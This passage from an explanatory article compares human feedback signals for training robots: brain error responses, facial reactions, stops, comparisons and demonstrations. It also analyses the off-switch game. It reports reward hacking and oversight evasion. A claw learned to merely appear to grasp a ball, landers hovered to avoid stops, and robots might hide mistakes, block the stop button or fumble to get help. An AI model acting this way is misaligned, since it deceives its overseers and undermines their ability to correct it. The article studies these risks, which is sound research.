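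But none of these experiments included facial or brain responses, and all the people were simulated except Ghosal's seven participants. The results for stops are the closest available guide to how reactions would compare, but they may be too favourable because a simulated button press is unambiguous.

### Why alarms mean less as a robot improves

How much doubt a flinch leaves depends on the base rate, the share of examined moments that contain errors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of errors and correctly passes 90% of non-errors, about as good as the ErrP detectors in the gesture experiments. If the robot errs in 5% of moments, real errors set off the detector in 4.5% of all moments (0.90 × 5%), and false alarms occur in another 9.5% (0.10 × 95%). Only about 32% of alarms are therefore right (4.5 / 14).

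One can also calculate how much the detector reduces uncertainty about whether an error occurred. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The information per moment is the overall uncertainty about whether the alarm will sound, minus what remains once one knows whether an error occurred. With errors in 5% of moments, this is H(0.14) − H(0.10) = 0.584 − 0.469, or about 0.12 bits. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates, for a perfect detector and for one that is right 70% of the time on both errors and non-errors.

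| Moments with an error | Correct alarms, 90% detector | Bits per moment, 90% detector | Bits per moment, 70% detector | Bits per moment, perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.08 |

Suppose someone judges which of two runs is better, either answer is equally likely beforehand, and she is right 75% of the time. Her answer gives 1 − H(0.25), or 0.19 bits. Watching a clumsy robot for one moment through the 90% detector gives nearly twice as much. When the robot errs only once in 100 moments, watching for one moment gives about an eighth as much as her answer. Better sensors would not solve this, because even a perfect detector gives only 0.08 bits when errors are that rare.

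Reactions make up for some of this by coming more often. A robot that acts every 1.5 seconds gives a person 2,400 moments an hour to react to. With the 90% detector, an hour of reactions provides about 860 bits when errors occur in 20% of moments, 280 bits at 5% and 60 bits at 1%. Someone who compares a pair of short clips every ten seconds provides about 68 bits an hour. Under these assumptions, reactions provide far more information than comparisons early in training, when errors are common, and roughly the same amount once errors are down to 1%.

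With the 70% detector, which resembles the one that Xu and colleagues tested in a maze, reactions already fall behind comparisons at a base rate of 5%. The hourly totals also favour reactions because they are calculated as if every moment were independent, but a robot's position changes little in 1.5 seconds and a distracted person may miss several errors in a row.

A comparison also contributes little if its outcome is nearly certain, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey. If a program can already predict someone's answer with 99% confidence, the answer carries at most 0.08 bits, the same as a perfect report of whether an error with a 1% probability occurred. But the program can look for pairs that differ clearly and whose outcome it can't predict. A robot that learns from reactions would have to do something questionable in front of the person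 to get the same benefit.

All these figures measure information about a single judgement, not about the person's whole goal. Suppose the robot has already learned that cups should stay on the table, and a motor slips and knocks one off. The woman's flinch is good evidence that an error occurred, but the robot learns nothing new about her wishes from it. If her reaction depends on her goal only through whether she noticed an error, it cannot carry more information about the goal than about the error.

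A person who flinches when a robot arm moves near a cup may want to protect the cup, keep the table dry or have the arm move more slowly. Telling eight equally likely goals apart takes three bits, and a yes-or-no signal provides at most one bit at a time. The same limit applies to an answer in a comparison, but the designer can choose two runs that differ only in speed, to learn which speed the person prefers. When the robot already knows the goal and has to work out which of its movements went wrong, it needs information about single errors, which reactions can provide.

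### How often people agree

Recent measurements suggest that 75% is a realistic accuracy for comparisons. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI systems on professional work, experts in the relevant occupations compared pairs of results and agreed with one another 71% of the time. If every pair has a right answer and each expert finds it independently with probability a, two experts agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 71% then implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time, so a comparison provides about 0.33 bits of information.

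Those comparisons took over an hour each on average. Comparing long pieces of work can therefore be a very slow way to collect information. Recording people's reactions as they use the work might be much faster, at least for faults that are easy to notice.

Agreement depends heavily on what people are judging. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests chatbots' emotional intelligence, three raters agreed on the better response 57.6% of the time on average. By the same calculation, that implies an accuracy of about 70%. In *MKA* (2026), experts agreed 99.8% of the time when checking professional tasks against objective criteria, such as whether a computed value was correct.

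People may disagree because they want different things, rather than because some of them made mistakes. In that case there is no single right answer, and the calculation above does not apply. They may also have no settled opinion, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a model on people's comparisons or ratings. The paper cites decades of research showing that people answer survey questions on matters they have never thought about. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

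Despite such problems, most major RLHF papers do not report agreement, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026).

Reactions might avoid the problem of invented opinions, because nobody asks for them. A person with no view about where the forks go probably won't flinch, whichever drawer the robot puts them in. This is plausible but untested. It also helps only if people who do have a view react, but in Janssens and colleagues' recipe study, people noticed mistakes without showing it.

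Agents can still learn when human raters disagree. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to runs with similar true scores. Agents trained on those ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings without human noise.

Researchers can also reduce noise in comparisons by asking several people about the same pair. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had at least three experts judge each pair of AI-written research reports and used the majority verdict. A live reaction happens only once. Several people can react to the same recording, but they have to set aside time to do it, which removes the main advantage of reactions over comparisons.

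### Faults that nobody can see

Asking more people doesn't help if they all miss the same fault. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated claw to grasp a ball, using only people's comparisons of short video clips. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only seemed to be grasping the ball. People preferred those clips because the view gave them little sense of depth. The researchers dealt with this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

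Reactions to the same video would have been no better, because the viewers believed the grasp had succeeded. They had no reason to grimace or step in, and their brains had no perceived error to respond to. Someone standing beside a real claw could have seen the gap, which suggests the person's view matters more here than the kind of feedback. Comparisons do offer more ways to check. A rater can replay a clip, ask for another angle or look at a record of the forces on the fingers, whereas an ErrP is over in less than a second.

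People can also reject good behaviour because of how it looks. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short clips of simulated robots. In some pairs, the clip with the higher true score looked clumsy or indirect, and most volunteers preferred the other clip, even though the screen showed both scores. An agent trained on those choices would learn to look smooth. Whether that is a fault depends on the goal, since someone who shares a kitchen with a robot may value smooth movement in itself.

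Comparisons protect against an agent that avoids criticism by doing nothing. The lander that hovered to avoid emergency stops would lose a comparison with one that landed safely, if the rater saw both. But if every available clip shows hovering, the comparison is uninformative too.

A fixed set of demonstrations is harder to game because the agent can't change the recordings or influence the demonstrator the way chatbots trained on users' ratings learned to influence their users. An agent that only copies demonstrations has no human judgement to exploit. It usually fails by copying the demonstrator's mistakes or drifting into situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

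This protection is weaker if the agent learns a reward from the demonstrations and then tries to maximise it. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave several rewards possible if another environment contains differences that never came up in the first. For example, if a robot learns from demonstrations in a kitchen with only plastic cups, the recordings could fit a reward that puts no value on glass. In a kitchen with wine glasses, the robot might break them to save time and still get a high learned reward.

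The protection also disappears if people give demonstrations in response to what the agent does. A robot that earns a bonus for receiving human help could then fumble on purpose to get that help. Q-OIL's designers had to guard against this risk.

### When a robot has reason to accept a stop

A robot that loses a point for every stop has a reason to prevent stops, whether by behaving well, hiding its mistakes or, if it gets the chance, blocking the stop button. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied when a robot would instead have an incentive to let people stop it.

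In the game, the robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure whether a particular action would help her. It can act without letting her intervene, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to allow it. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), models the uncertainty as a move by nature, which picks the value of the action before play begins. The person knows the value, but the robot knows only how likely each value is.

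Suppose the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting for her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does better by leaving the off switch alone because her decision gives it information it lacks.

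If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so waiting is better only if e is below 0.05. In this example, waiting is better only if the person makes fewer mistakes than the robot would make by acting on its best guess. A robot that was certain would never gain by waiting, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue for agents that remain uncertain about their goals.

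The same reasoning applies when a detector triggers the button for the person. With the 90% detector and errors in 1% of moments, an alarm means only an 8% chance of a real error. Stopping is worthwhile only if an error does more than 11 times as much harm as a needless stop. A short pause to ask a question is so much less disruptive than an error that it meets this condition fairly often, which is a good argument for the approach Stiber and colleagues took with their bench-building arm.

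The game also suggests a different way to train on stops. RLIF treats each stop as a loss, while a robot that used Jeon's formula would treat it as evidence about what the person wants. Such a robot could learn that its action was bad without having any reason to block the button, since blocking it would not make the action any better. But it would still depend on the person seeing the problem, and she would let it carry on if its claw only seemed to grasp the ball.

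Relying on this result is also somewhat circular. The game assumes a robot whose goal is already to do what is best for the person and that is only uncertain what that is. Error signals are supposed to help produce such a robot, so the game cannot show that training on them will succeed.

The table compares the main signals. A dagger (†) marks cells based on an argument or a related experiment because direct evidence is lacking.

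| Signal | Information | Noise | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Can rank any two runs, but gives one answer at a time | Experts agreed about 71% of the time on long, professional work | The claw learned to look as if it had grasped the ball |
| Fixed demonstration | Most informative per example when the person is skilled | Less useful than comparisons when the person is unreliable | The agent cannot change the recording, but could exploit a reward learned from it † |
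| Correction | Shows a better run from one starting point, if the person steers well | Better than the robot's own action in 52 to 70% of cases | The robot might fumble to get help † |
| Stop or takeover | Good evidence of what to avoid, little of what to do | Some operators' timing varied by several seconds | Simulated landers hovered to avoid stops |
| Facial reaction | Separates good events from bad ones better than it shows how bad they were | Detectors ranged from chance to about 78% accuracy when people exaggerated | Posed expressions could mislead the agent † |
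| Brain response | Can identify a single wrong action, but has no direct test against comparisons or demonstrations † | Balanced accuracy of about 90% at best, often much lower | Hard for people to fake, but blind to hidden faults † |
| User complaint | Often includes what was wrong | Mixes errors with changes of mind and unclear requests | A coding agent asked questions to put off risky edits |
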